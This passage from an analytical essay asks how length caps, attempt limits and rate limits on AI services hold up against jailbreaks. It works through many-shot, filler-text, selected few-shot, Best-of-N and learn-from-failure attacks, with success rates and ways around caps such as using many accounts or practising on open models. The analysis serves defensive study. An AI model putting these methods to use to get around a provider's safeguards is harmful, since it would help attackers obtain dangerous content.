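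That result does not show that the puzzle required too much computation for the crawlers, because many crawlers do not run the code on a web page and would fail even the easiest puzzle. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy pointed out in August 2025 that Anubis's default puzzle took only about 65,000 hashes, a fraction of a second's work, and that a solution remained valid for a week. A crawler could therefore solve one puzzle and copy thousands of pages. Dwork and Naor had tried to rule out this kind of saving for bulk users. The same month, the code-hosting service Codeberg reported that AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. Like greylisting, Anubis worked mainly against software whose makers had not yet adapted it.

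### Millions of messages or one answer

At Storm's rate of one sale per 12.4 million messages, a 43-second puzzle per message would require 17 years of computing for each sale. Few pharmacies could afford that for a $100 order if they had to pay for the computers.

Some people who misuse language models also send millions of requests, but each request can be worth much more to them than a spam message is to a spammer. The campaigns that copied Claude's answers involved over 16 million exchanges. A 43-second puzzle on each exchange would have required about 8,000 days of computing, or $8,000 at Laurie and Clayton's price of a dollar a day. That is a negligible expense for a company that trains its own models. Mass fraud with model-written messages is closer to spam, because each message is worth less to the sender.

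Unlike a spammer, someone attacking a language model may need only one dangerous answer. A jailbreak with a 2% success rate needs fifty tries on average, which would take 36 minutes at 43 seconds each. That is less than the 43 minutes a day that the average computer owner in Laurie and Clayton's calculation would have had to spend to send 60 legitimate emails.

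## Length caps against many-example and short attacks

Unlike a price per request, a length cap can stop some attacks completely, because an attack that needs a longer prompt than the provider accepts will fail no matter how much the attacker pays. At the start of 2023, the context window itself acted as a cap. It held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). By April 2024, some models accepted a million tokens or more, and researchers had found an attack that used the extra length.

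### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges, called "shots", in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the question they want answered.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) described the attack and tested it on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. Against Claude 2.0, five examples never worked, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent and deceitful content. On a test of malicious personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers.

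When the questions asked for help with malicious acts, the success rate was still rising as prompts approached 70,000 tokens. If those prompts held 256 examples, the most that Anthropic reports testing, each example averaged about 270 tokens. The illustrative 4,000-token cap from earlier would leave room for about 14 examples.

### What a cap adds to training

Anil and colleagues found that the attack's strength follows a power law:

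−E[log *P*(harmful response)] = *Cn*^(−*α*) + *K*.

Here *n* is the number of examples, *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response, and E is the average over many harmful questions. The left side falls as harmful responses become more likely, so it measures the model's resistance. *C* sets how much resistance the attacker has to overcome, *α* sets how quickly more examples reduce it, and *K* is the level it never drops below. If *K* is zero, the relation is a straight line with steepness *α* on a graph with logarithmic scales.

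Ordinary safety training and training the model to respond harmlessly to attacks with up to ten examples both shifted this line by raising *C*. Neither did much to change its slope, *α*, so the attacker could still succeed by adding more examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of power law for Llama-3.1-8B, a newer open model.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a cap and training work better together. Suppose *α* is 0.5, *K* is zero, and training doubles *C* from 8 to 16. The chance of a harmful response to a single question is then *e*^(−*C*/√*n*).

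| Examples in the prompt | Chance before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% |

After training, the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same chance of success. This matters little in a large context window, where someone who used 256 examples can use 1,024 instead. But if a cap allows only 16 examples, the attacker can't compensate by adding more, and the chance of success falls from 14% to 1.8%. Anil and colleagues similarly thought that raising *C* might be enough for models with a limited context.

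They were less hopeful about the long run, because combining the examples with another kind of jailbreak reduced the number needed. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from examples, which means a higher *α*. If *α* rose from 0.5 to 0.67 in the calculation, an attack with 16 examples would succeed about 8% of the time after training instead of 1.8%. A provider might therefore have to tighten its cap as its models improved, while customers found more uses for long prompts.

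### Adding a warning instead

Anthropic said that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it preferred a solution that let customers keep the benefits of long inputs. It reported more success with methods that classify or modify a prompt before the model sees it, one of which reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Anil and colleagues got that figure by putting a warning about jailbreaks before and after a prompt with 205 examples, not by blocking suspicious prompts. Putting examples of refusals at the beginning instead lowered the rate only to 54%. They had not yet measured how much the warnings would affect the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

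A more recent defense adds a single example of a refusal at the end of the prompt. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o. Scores on two tests of long-document work fell by at most 0.7 points. The same example at the start lowered Llama's rate only to 58%, which fits Anil and colleagues' disappointing result with refusals at the beginning.

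If such additions keep working, they are better than a cap for anyone with a long document to analyse. But most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested had looked just as strong before attackers adapted to them. An attacker may find wording that makes a model disregard a warning, but a 4,000-token cap blocks a 70,000-token prompt however it is worded.

### Long prompts with nothing harmful in them

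Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that many-shot attacks may not need harmful examples, so a provider that looks for such examples could miss some attacks. They tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 questions chosen because models refused to answer them when asked directly.

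One experiment used sets of 128, 512 or 2,048 examples that filled the same space, to separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples. Success depended mainly on prompt length. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. On those models, meaningless placeholder text and a single repeated exchange also worked as well as harmful examples or better.

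Safety training may be partly responsible. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples made Llama-3.1-8B more vulnerable and harmless ones did not. After tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Training a model to resist harmful examples may therefore leave it open to other kinds of long prompt.

These results favour a cap over a filter for harmful examples, because placeholder text contains nothing harmful for the filter to detect. Even against the original attack, a filter for a particular format is easy to evade. Anil and colleagues found that changing the format of the examples left *α* about the same and seemed, if anything, to make the attack more effective. A cap stops all these variants if they exceed it. However, the question at the end of the prompt and its answer are still harmful, so a classifier that examines those could catch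 an attack that a filter for examples would miss.

Most of the prompts in Kim and colleagues' tests also included an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave, so length was not the only factor. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length.

The attacks that included a malicious instruction also had an early peak in success. With question-and-answer examples, they were especially effective at 512 to 1,024 tokens, less effective at longer lengths, and more effective again near the maximum. A cap of 4,000 tokens would stop the long attacks but not those at the early peak. A cap of 500 tokens, or about 1,750 characters, might stop most of those too, but it would also reject many ordinary emails that a user might want to summarise.

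### How much a cap would take from the attacker

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, also raised success rates by adding long, harmless text. On 80 harmful requests, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.7% to 58.8%. But the added text was related to the request, and random web-page code had much less effect. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' success with meaningless filler. The difference may arise because Kim and colleagues' prompts contained malicious instructions or were longer.

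Shah and colleagues tested long and short attacks on the same requests, so their results give a rough idea of what a length cap would achieve. The long attacks in the table below are many-shot jailbreaking and their own method. The short attacks are the plain request and PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request after each refusal.

| Model | Best long attack | Best short attack |
|---|---|---|
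| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5% | 58% |

If these were the only methods available, a cap would more than halve the success rate on Llama and Gemini. It would make a modest difference on Qwen and none on Mistral, which answered most of the plain requests. The cap probably looks more effective here than it is, because PAIR was weak in these tests. It did worse than the plain request on three of the four models, perhaps because each model had to write the attacks on itself.

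A cap can also lead an attacker to send several short prompts instead of one long one. Shah and colleagues calculated how an attacker should divide a fixed token budget between longer prompts and more tries. With 10,000 tokens, the best choice was about 1,000 tokens of added text, which allows nine tries. With 50,000 tokens, it was about 10,000, which allows five. A 4,000-token cap would not affect the first attacker, but the second would have to shorten its prompts and could send 12. Success also grows with repeated tries, so the attacker might not lose much unless the provider limited attempts as well.

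### A few well-chosen examples

*Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, June 2024) describes a way to do with a handful of examples what had taken hundreds. It appeared about two months after Anthropic announced the many-shot attack. The new attack was aimed at models with small context windows, which in effect impose a length cap.

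The main improvement was to search for the most effective examples instead of choosing them at random. On Llama-2-7B, the attack succeeded 26% of the time with four random examples and 96% with four selected ones. Both versions also changed the format of the prompt, and without those changes the attack almost always failed on this model. Against GPT-4, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with one or two selected examples.

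A shorter prompt requires the attacker to search longer. Each search on an open model tried eight sets of examples in each of 128 rounds, or about 1,000 sets in all. Someone with a copy of the model can do this in private. A similar search against a model that only its provider can run would take many requests, so a rate limit or an attempt cap could interfere with it.

A cap low enough to exclude even a few examples would be hard to set. Chen, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of harmful examples from one to 16 and tracked how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B internally represented a harmful question. The representation moved steadily away from those of other harmful questions and towards those of harmless ones, and by 16 examples it was entirely among the harmless ones. Sixteen examples of 270 tokens each would only just exceed a 4,000-token cap, and shorter examples would fit easily.

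Newer models seem to resist attacks that use a few examples much better, at least when the attacker has not selected the examples for that model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six fixed ways of disguising a request, including putting a few examples before it. In almost 47,000 attempts on each model, the six methods together succeeded 80 times against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Claude Fable 5.

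### Attacks that need no examples

Most published attacks fit under any length cap a general-purpose service could adopt. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) measured the average length of prompts from several attack methods on small open models.

| Type of attack | Average prompt, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 17–20 |
| Replacing words in the request | 20–24 |
| Adding a short string of text | 37–42 |
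| Rewriting by a second model | 110–149 |
| Long fixed template with a search | 473–563 |
| Template that evolves during the search | 855–1,531 |

Even the longest of these uses less than two fifths of the 4,000-token cap. A cap of 500 tokens would exclude the evolved templates and many of the fixed ones, but allow all the rest. In a separate test on Mistral-7B, however, Mura and colleagues found that even at these lengths, putting more text before the request made success more likely for the same amount of searching. A very strict cap might therefore make even short attacks somewhat harder.

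Franco's tests of short attacks on recent models used 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful. One attack sent a single message that rephrased the request persuasively. The other used a second model to try different wordings and improve the promising ones.

| Model | One persuasive message | Search over wordings |
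|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.6% | 8.8% |

A length cap would probably have stopped very few of these attacks, because Mura and colleagues found that prompts from the same search method averaged 114 to 149 tokens. The search usually succeeded within one or two refinements, so a modest limit on rounds would not have helped much either. Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a stronger attacking model than was used on Fable 5, so the increase may not be entirely due to Fable 5.1 itself.

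On capable models, many-shot jailbreaking was already one of the weaker options by 2026. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks with 32 examples succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks with 256 examples succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Against GPT-4o, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded 46% of the time, and an automated attack over several turns succeeded 89% of the time. If a length cap stopped only the many-shot attack, an attacker who knew about the other two could use them instead.

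All four of those models are older than the ones Franco tested, and Franco's prompts included at most a few examples. How the strongest models of late 2026 would respond to hundreds of examples is therefore uncertain. If they are still vulnerable, a cap could matter more for them than for GPT-4o, because short attacks rarely succeed against the newer models.

Comparisons between studies are also risky because researchers judge success differently. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a 96% success rate for attacks in less common languages when they checked the answers for certain keywords, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the answers were harmful. Anil and colleagues used a classifier that detects refusals, so some of the successes they counted may have been answers of little use to an attacker. Comparisons within Franco's study,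 or within Chen, Zhang and colleagues' study, are more reliable than any comparison between the two.

### Splitting a long prompt

An attacker facing a cap on each message could try to spread the examples over several messages. At 4,000 tokens each, a 70,000-token attack would take 18. A cap on the whole conversation would stop this however the attacker divided the examples, because the model needs all of them in its context at once. The provider would have to count uploaded files, search results and anything the service remembers from earlier sessions toward that cap, since these also take up context.

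Starting a new session does not help an attacker who needs hundreds of examples in one context, because the new context is empty. If a harmful task can be split into harmless-looking requests, though, the attacker can send them in separate sessions. Each request may be short and make sense by itself, so a length cap has no effect on this method.

A cap on turns is meant to stop attacks that develop over a conversation, but many of these succeed in the first or second turn. *PsychJail* (2026) describes an attack that tries to persuade a model over up to five turns. Against each of four models, the median success took one turn and the average took under 1.5. The attacking model was rewarded in training for succeeding early, so other attacks may well need more turns. *ADVERSA* (2026) allowed up to ten rounds, and all four successes against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 came in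 the first or second round, though it tested only five conversations per model.

Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing chat would not have prevented any of those four successes, though it might have hindered gradual escalation. Starting a new chat cleared up the confusion that Microsoft was worried about, but it would also have given an attacker another try.

### What users would lose

Long contexts are now a large part of what customers pay for. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists long-context reasoning and agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself, among the model's main strengths. An agent's context grows with every file it reads and every result it receives. If each file took up 2,000 tokens, two files would fill the context of an agent capped at 4,000 tokens.

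Raising the cap enough for ordinary documents would give the attacker back most of the prompt length that the lower cap removed. For example, a 50-page contract with 3,000 characters per page is about 43,000 tokens at 3.5 characters per token, and a cap that admits it also admits around 150 many-shot examples. In the earlier calculation, an attack with 150 examples would succeed 52% of the time before training and 27% afterwards, compared with 14% and 1.8% for one with 16 examples.

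A very high cap might have little effect on users. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that agents' performance had dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even on models with context windows of more than a million tokens. Users of those models may not have gained much from longer contexts, though this is less likely to be true of newer models. A cap this high would still allow Anil and colleagues' 70,000-token prompts. It would be more useful against the attacks that Kim and colleagues studied, which became much more effective close to the models' 128,000-token maximum.

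Agents might also be safer with shorter contexts, but the evidence is mixed. In early experiments, Shah and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was more likely to carry out a harmful task when it came up partway through a long series of steps than when they asked for it directly. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports that an agent that refuses at first may not keep refusing, although the effect is small for the strongest models. In *When Refusals Fail*, longer contexts changed refusal rates unpredictably, and some models refused much more often. A cap on an agent's context could therefore make one model safer and another less safe.

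### Different caps for different uses

A single cap for everyone has to be high enough for the customer with the longest documents. A provider could instead set the cap by task. A shop's customer-service assistant rarely needs more than a few hundred tokens from a user, so the shop could set a strict cap without annoying many people. A coding agent needs a much higher cap. Attackers would presumably target the coding agent, but the provider could then concentrate its more expensive content safeguards there.

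A provider could also reserve long prompts for accounts with a verified identity or a good payment history. An attacker could still buy or steal such an account, but that expense only has to make long prompts more expensive than the attacker's next cheapest method. In the earlier example, a long prompt cost 20 cents per answer and the next cheapest method cost 50 cents. Suppose a trusted account costs $50 and yields a hundred answers before the provider closes it. The long prompt then costs 70 cents per answer, so the attacker is better off with the short one. For this attacker, the restriction has the same effect as a ban on long prompts, and the lawyer can still check the contract.

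A provider could also accept long prompts from everyone but add a warning or an example of a refusal only to those over a certain length, or send long prompts to a stricter classifier. The example that Chen, Zhang and colleagues added took about a twentieth of a second on a prompt with 64 examples, a delay few people with a long document would notice.

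## Attempt limits against repeated sampling

Most short attacks fit under any practical length cap, but many of them fail at first and work only because the attacker can try again. An attempt cap limits these retries, and how much protection it gives depends on how quickly the attacker's chance of success rises with the number of tries.

### Why trying again works

A language model usually samples each token from several likely ones, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Small changes in wording add more variation, since a model may refuse one version of a request and accept another with the same meaning.

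Harmful requests also differ greatly in how often they get through. Suppose half of an attacker's requests have a 4% chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The average is about 2%, as in the earlier examples, but with repeated tries, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once grows much more slowly than if every request had a 2% chance.

| Tries per request | Every request at 2% | Half at 4%, half at 0.01% |
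|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% |

With a cap of fifty tries, the attacker would still get answers to most of the easy requests but hardly any of the hard ones.

### Ten thousand tries per request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Their attack sends copies of a request with small random changes until one gets a harmful answer or the attempts run out. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 89% of 159 harmful requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time.

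The researchers checked the successes by hand and counted any answer with relevant information, even if it was incomplete, though they describe most of the answers as comprehensive. The version that Hughes and colleagues (2025) presented at the NeurIPS conference adds that the attack also worked on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. How success grew with the number of tries is more useful for judging a cap.

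With random changes to the prompt, the attack succeeded within 500 tries on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, about 22 times the rate for resending the same prompt. A provider that blocked only exact repeats would stop only the weaker version of the attack. Making the model's answers less random would not be enough either. When Hughes and colleagues minimized the randomness of the models' answers, the success rate after 10,000 tries fell by less than one percentage point for Claude 3 Opus and by 28 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models.

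### What a cap leaves

Hughes and colleagues found that success roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*).

Here *N* is the number of tries per request, *a* reflects how well the model resists at the start, and *b* sets how quickly that resistance falls with more tries. The logarithm is natural.

If *b* is 0.3, a cap of 100 tries would cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78% at 10,000 tries to an estimated 37%. The 78% rate makes the left side of the equation 0.248. Cutting the number of tries to 100 multiplies that by 100^0.3, or about 4, which gives 0.99 and a success rate of 37%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same data, puts *b* at 0.312 for this model, which lowers the estimate to 35%.

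Hughes and colleagues observed a 41% success rate at 100 tries. The estimate is too low because it starts from the result at 10,000 tries, which is slightly below the fitted curve, so every estimate for fewer tries is too low as well. The next table uses both of Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted values, *a* and *b*, for three models.

| Tries per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
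|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 23% | 3% |
| 50 | 36% | 46% | 10% |
| 100 | 44% | 55% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 79% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 91% | 55% |

These figures are a few points higher than the observed ones, at least at 10,000 tries. A cap of 100 removes 99% of the tries but only about half of the successes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the easy requests need few tries. It removes about three quarters of the successes against Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was harder to break in the early tries. Running the attack on GPT-4o with up to 100 tries per request cost $9, including a second model to judge the answers, so price would have been little obstacle to an attacker.

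The table probably understates the effect of a cap on a whole account, because its figures are based on a fresh allowance for every request. Someone with five questions and fifty tries in total has ten tries per question. At the 19% rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they should expect about one answer. An altered prompt that works for one question does not generally work for the next, so an attacker with many questions usually has to repeat the search for each one.

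A length cap can make an attempt cap more effective. Hughes and colleagues also put a many-shot prompt with 100 examples in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That prompt alone succeeded 6.3% of the time. Combining it with random changes reduced the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. A 4,000-token cap would probably rule out a prompt with that many examples. The attacker would then have only random changes, which succeed about 55% of the time within 274 tries, according to the fitted curve.

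Deciding what counts as an attempt is harder. Since a cap of fifty cannot apply to everything a customer sends, the provider would have to count something narrower, such as refusals, flagged messages or near-copies of the same request.

### Waiting out a rate limit

With a limit of fifty tries a day, one account would need 200 days to make 10,000 tries. An attacker with 200 accounts would need one day, and the accounts would cost $200 at the earlier illustrative price of a dollar each. At Anthropic's standard limit of 4,000 requests a minute, one account could finish in two and a half minutes.

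Even an attacker with only one account does not usually have to wait 200 days. According to the fitted curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an attacker who makes fifty tries a day has a 36% chance of getting an answer on the first day, 58% within a week and 70% within a month. The remaining 170 days add only 12 percentage points.

For someone who gives up after a week, then, a limit of fifty a day works like a cap of 350 tries.

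### Where the power law comes from

A power law is surprising for repeated tries. If a request has a chance *p* of success on each try, the chance that all *N* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual requests follow this exponential pattern. The slower power law appears only in the average across requests, because a few requests are extremely hard.

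Suppose that, close to zero, the density of requests with chance *p* is *Cp*^(*b*−1), where *C* is a constant. For small *p*, the chance that all tries fail is close to *e*^(−*Np*). Averaging over requests gives

share of requests still unanswered ≈ ∫ *Cp*^(*b*−1) *e*^(−*Np*) d*p* = *C*Γ(*b*)*N*^(−*b*),

where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(*b*) is just another constant. When most requests have succeeded, this share is nearly equal to −log(success rate), so the formula matches the one that Hughes and colleagues fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires this pattern among the hardest requests.

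After *N* tries per request, the requests still unanswered are mostly those with less than about a 1/*N* chance of success on each try. Making ten times as many tries divides their number by 10^*b*, which is about two when *b* is 0.312. An attacker who has already made a thousand tries on each request therefore needs about nine thousand more on each remaining one to halve the number still unanswered.

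Llama 3 8B was an exception. The attack eventually succeeded on every request, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average, and success grew faster than a power law.

The exponent depends on the requests as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear partly because test designers choose questions with a spread of difficulty. A value of *b* from a public test may therefore not hold for the requests a provider worries about most.

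### Predicting many tries from a few

Sending 10,000 variants of every request is expensive, so a provider may want to estimate a determined attacker's success without running the whole attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a method called SABER that uses a smaller test to predict success at large numbers of tries, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

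SABER models the chances of success for different requests as following a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. A small *α* means that many requests are close to impossible, so the success rate grows slowly with more tries. The tester sends each request *n* times, counts the successes, and finds the values of *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely. This avoids treating a request that failed every time as if it could never succeed, since a request with a 1% chance per try has a 37% chance of failing all 100 of 100 tries.

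The version that usually worked best starts from the success rate the tester measured at *n* tries and predicts

success at *N* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success at *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests within a provider's cap of fifty tries, and *α* is 0.3. An attacker with ten accounts has 500 tries. The share of requests that fail falls from 80% to 80% × 0.1^0.3, or 40%, so the attack succeeds on 60%. A test with one account would make the cap look strong because it would measure only a third of that success rate.

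When Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. In a simulation with 159 requests, 50 tries per request gave almost the same estimates of *α* and *β* as 1,000 did. A provider could therefore learn a good deal about attackers who use many accounts from a test that stays within its own cap.

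Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. Under a cap of ten tries, ADV-LLM would be the stronger attack, so a provider that tested only random changes would underestimate what an attacker could do.

### Is it really a power law?

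*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent rises slowly with the number of tries, because extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires. Fitted to results with up to 100 variants per request, Biroli's model predicted success at 10,000 variants on several open language models that are small by current standards (3 to 9 billion parameters). Most of the experiments altered the numbers that represent the text inside the language model, which an outside customer cannot do, but the structure of Biroli's model also held for changes to the text itself.

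Some of Hughes and colleagues' results fit this account. Success against GPT-4o grew slightly faster than their power law, and forecasts from 1,000 tries were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. But the forecasts' average error for text was only 4.4 points, so the power law is a reasonable approximation over a tenfold range. A provider that relied on it over a hundredfold range would be more likely to underestimate a persistent attacker.

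Biroli's analysis also suggests that a cap should count answers instead of prompts. For hard requests, a few answers to each variant help the attacker about as much as the same number of additional variants. A service that returns several answers to one request would have to count each answer as a try.

### When success grows exponentially

Random changes are a crude way to use many tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied what happens when the attacker also adds text designed to weaken the model's refusals, which they call prompt injection. Without this text, the share of requests that failed shrank roughly as *N*^(−*ν*), a power law. With it, the share shrank roughly as

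*N*^(−*ν*) × *e*^(−*μN*).

The exponential factor appears if even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success per try. No request can then keep failing for very long. If the minimum is 1%, *μ* is about 0.01.

In a hypothetical example that isolates the exponential factor's effect on a cap, two attacks both succeed on 40% of requests within fifty tries and have *ν* = 0.3, but only the second has the factor, with *μ* = 0.01.

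| Tries allowed | Power law only | With exponential factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 51% | 70% |
| 500 | 70% | 99.7% |

A strict cap prevents more successes in the exponential attack, because without it the attacker would soon get every request answered. A cap of 500 tries would be almost useless against that attack, though it would still protect 30% of requests from the first. An attacker could also defeat the strict cap by using ten accounts with fifty tries each.

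Which case applies depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model. When Halder and colleagues added the adversarial text, success against a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still roughly followed a power law, but success against Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, grew considerably faster. A provider with a well-defended model may therefore have more room for error in setting its cap.

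Biroli offers another explanation for the exponential growth. Any test contains a limited number of requests, one of which is the hardest. Once there are enough tries to have a real chance of succeeding on even that request, the average has to fall exponentially, whatever the wider pattern. The disagreement matters for predicting attacks on requests outside the test, but it matters less to an attacker with a short list of questions, because that list also has a hardest question.

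### Attackers who learn from failure

The Best-of-N attack changes prompts at random, without using failed attempts to improve later ones. Attacks that do use them need far fewer attempts, so a cap calculated for random changes may be much too high.

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attack that uses a judge model's scores to improve its prompts. They allowed up to 100 tries for each of 50 harmful requests and recorded how the success rate varied with the limit. The table gives the share of requests that produced nearly complete instructions and, in brackets, the share that produced a detailed guide a novice could follow.

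| Model | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% (28%) | 74% (46%) | 90% (72%) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% (48%) | 96% (78%) | 100% (90%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% (36%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (90%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% (62%) | 100% (88%) | 100% (94%) |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that limiting attempts can protect stronger models significantly but has little effect on weaker ones. This holds for nearly complete instructions, where a cap of ten attempts would cut the success rate on gpt-oss-120B from 90% to 40% but make no difference on Qwen3-8B.

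The conclusion is less convincing for the detailed guides. A cap of ten attempts cuts the rate on Llama 3.1 70B from 90% to 36%, proportionally as large a reduction as on gpt-oss-120B. Attackers with little expertise may need the more detailed answers, so a cap could hinder them even on a model that gives an expert enough help within ten attempts.

Jain and colleagues found similar growth on more capable models, though at much lower rates. In their 21 scenarios, an AI attacker tries to make a model break the rules of a task, for example by revealing a password or accepting a paper because of a forged review score. Most scenarios involve prompt injection or leaks of private information, so the results may not carry over to requests for dangerous knowledge. The researchers ran 945 contests of up to 15 rounds, and the model started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

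| Model under attack | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Attack success was still rising at the fifteenth round, so these figures are not an upper limit. A one-round test would have made all three models look almost invulnerable.

Much of the growth seems to come from the attacker learning from its earlier tries. In three of the scenarios, an attacker that could see those tries and the model's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Without that history, but still with 15 tries, it succeeded in none of 36.

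In another test on three scenarios, giving the model a memory of earlier rounds reduced the attack success rate from 57% of contests to 31%. When the attacker's instructions were adapted to the model's memory, the rate fell further, to 15%. Each figure comes from only 54 contests, but the results point to a possible drawback of caps on turns. A limit that forces users to start a new conversation also removes the failed attempts that might have made the model more cautious.

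Attackers can produce the same imbalance on purpose. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that removes failed turns from the target model's context but keeps a record of why they failed. It outperformed the best earlier attacks by up to 53% with the same number of queries. Weaker attacking models with this record also beat stronger ones without it. An attempt cap therefore gives less protection as attacks improve, because each allowed attempt is more likely to succeed.

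### Practising on a model without a cap

Anyone can download the four models in Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' test and attack them as many times as they like. The researchers took 40 of the most harmful attacks they had found against gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to models that only their providers can run. The attacks produced nearly complete instructions 70% of the time on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

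A cap of ten attempts would hardly hinder an attacker on the first two models if the attacker had practised elsewhere. The cap would matter more on the Claude models, where most of the prepared attacks failed and the attacker would need more attempts to adapt them.

Jain and colleagues saw a similar difference when they replayed the inputs from successful contests. The attack worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on a different model in only 12%. A cap thus gives the most protection against attackers who have to search on the capped model.

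### What an evaluation should report

The reported success rate of the same attack on gpt-oss-120B could be 28%, 40%, 72% or 90%, depending on the number of tries and the standard for success. An attack success rate is useful for setting a cap on attempts only if the evaluation states how many tries it allowed for each request. The evaluation should also state whether the attacker could learn from failures and whether the model remembered them.

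A provider with a cap of fifty tries per account should at least publish the success rate at fifty tries. Rates at 500 and 5,000 would cover attackers with ten and a hundred accounts. If testing that many is too expensive, the provider could estimate them from the smaller test and give a margin of error. Software that Feng and colleagues released with SABER can do this and can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. In the earlier example, where the attack succeeded on 20% of requests within fifty tries, reaching 60% takes about 500 tries and reaching 80% takes about 5,000, or a hundred accounts.

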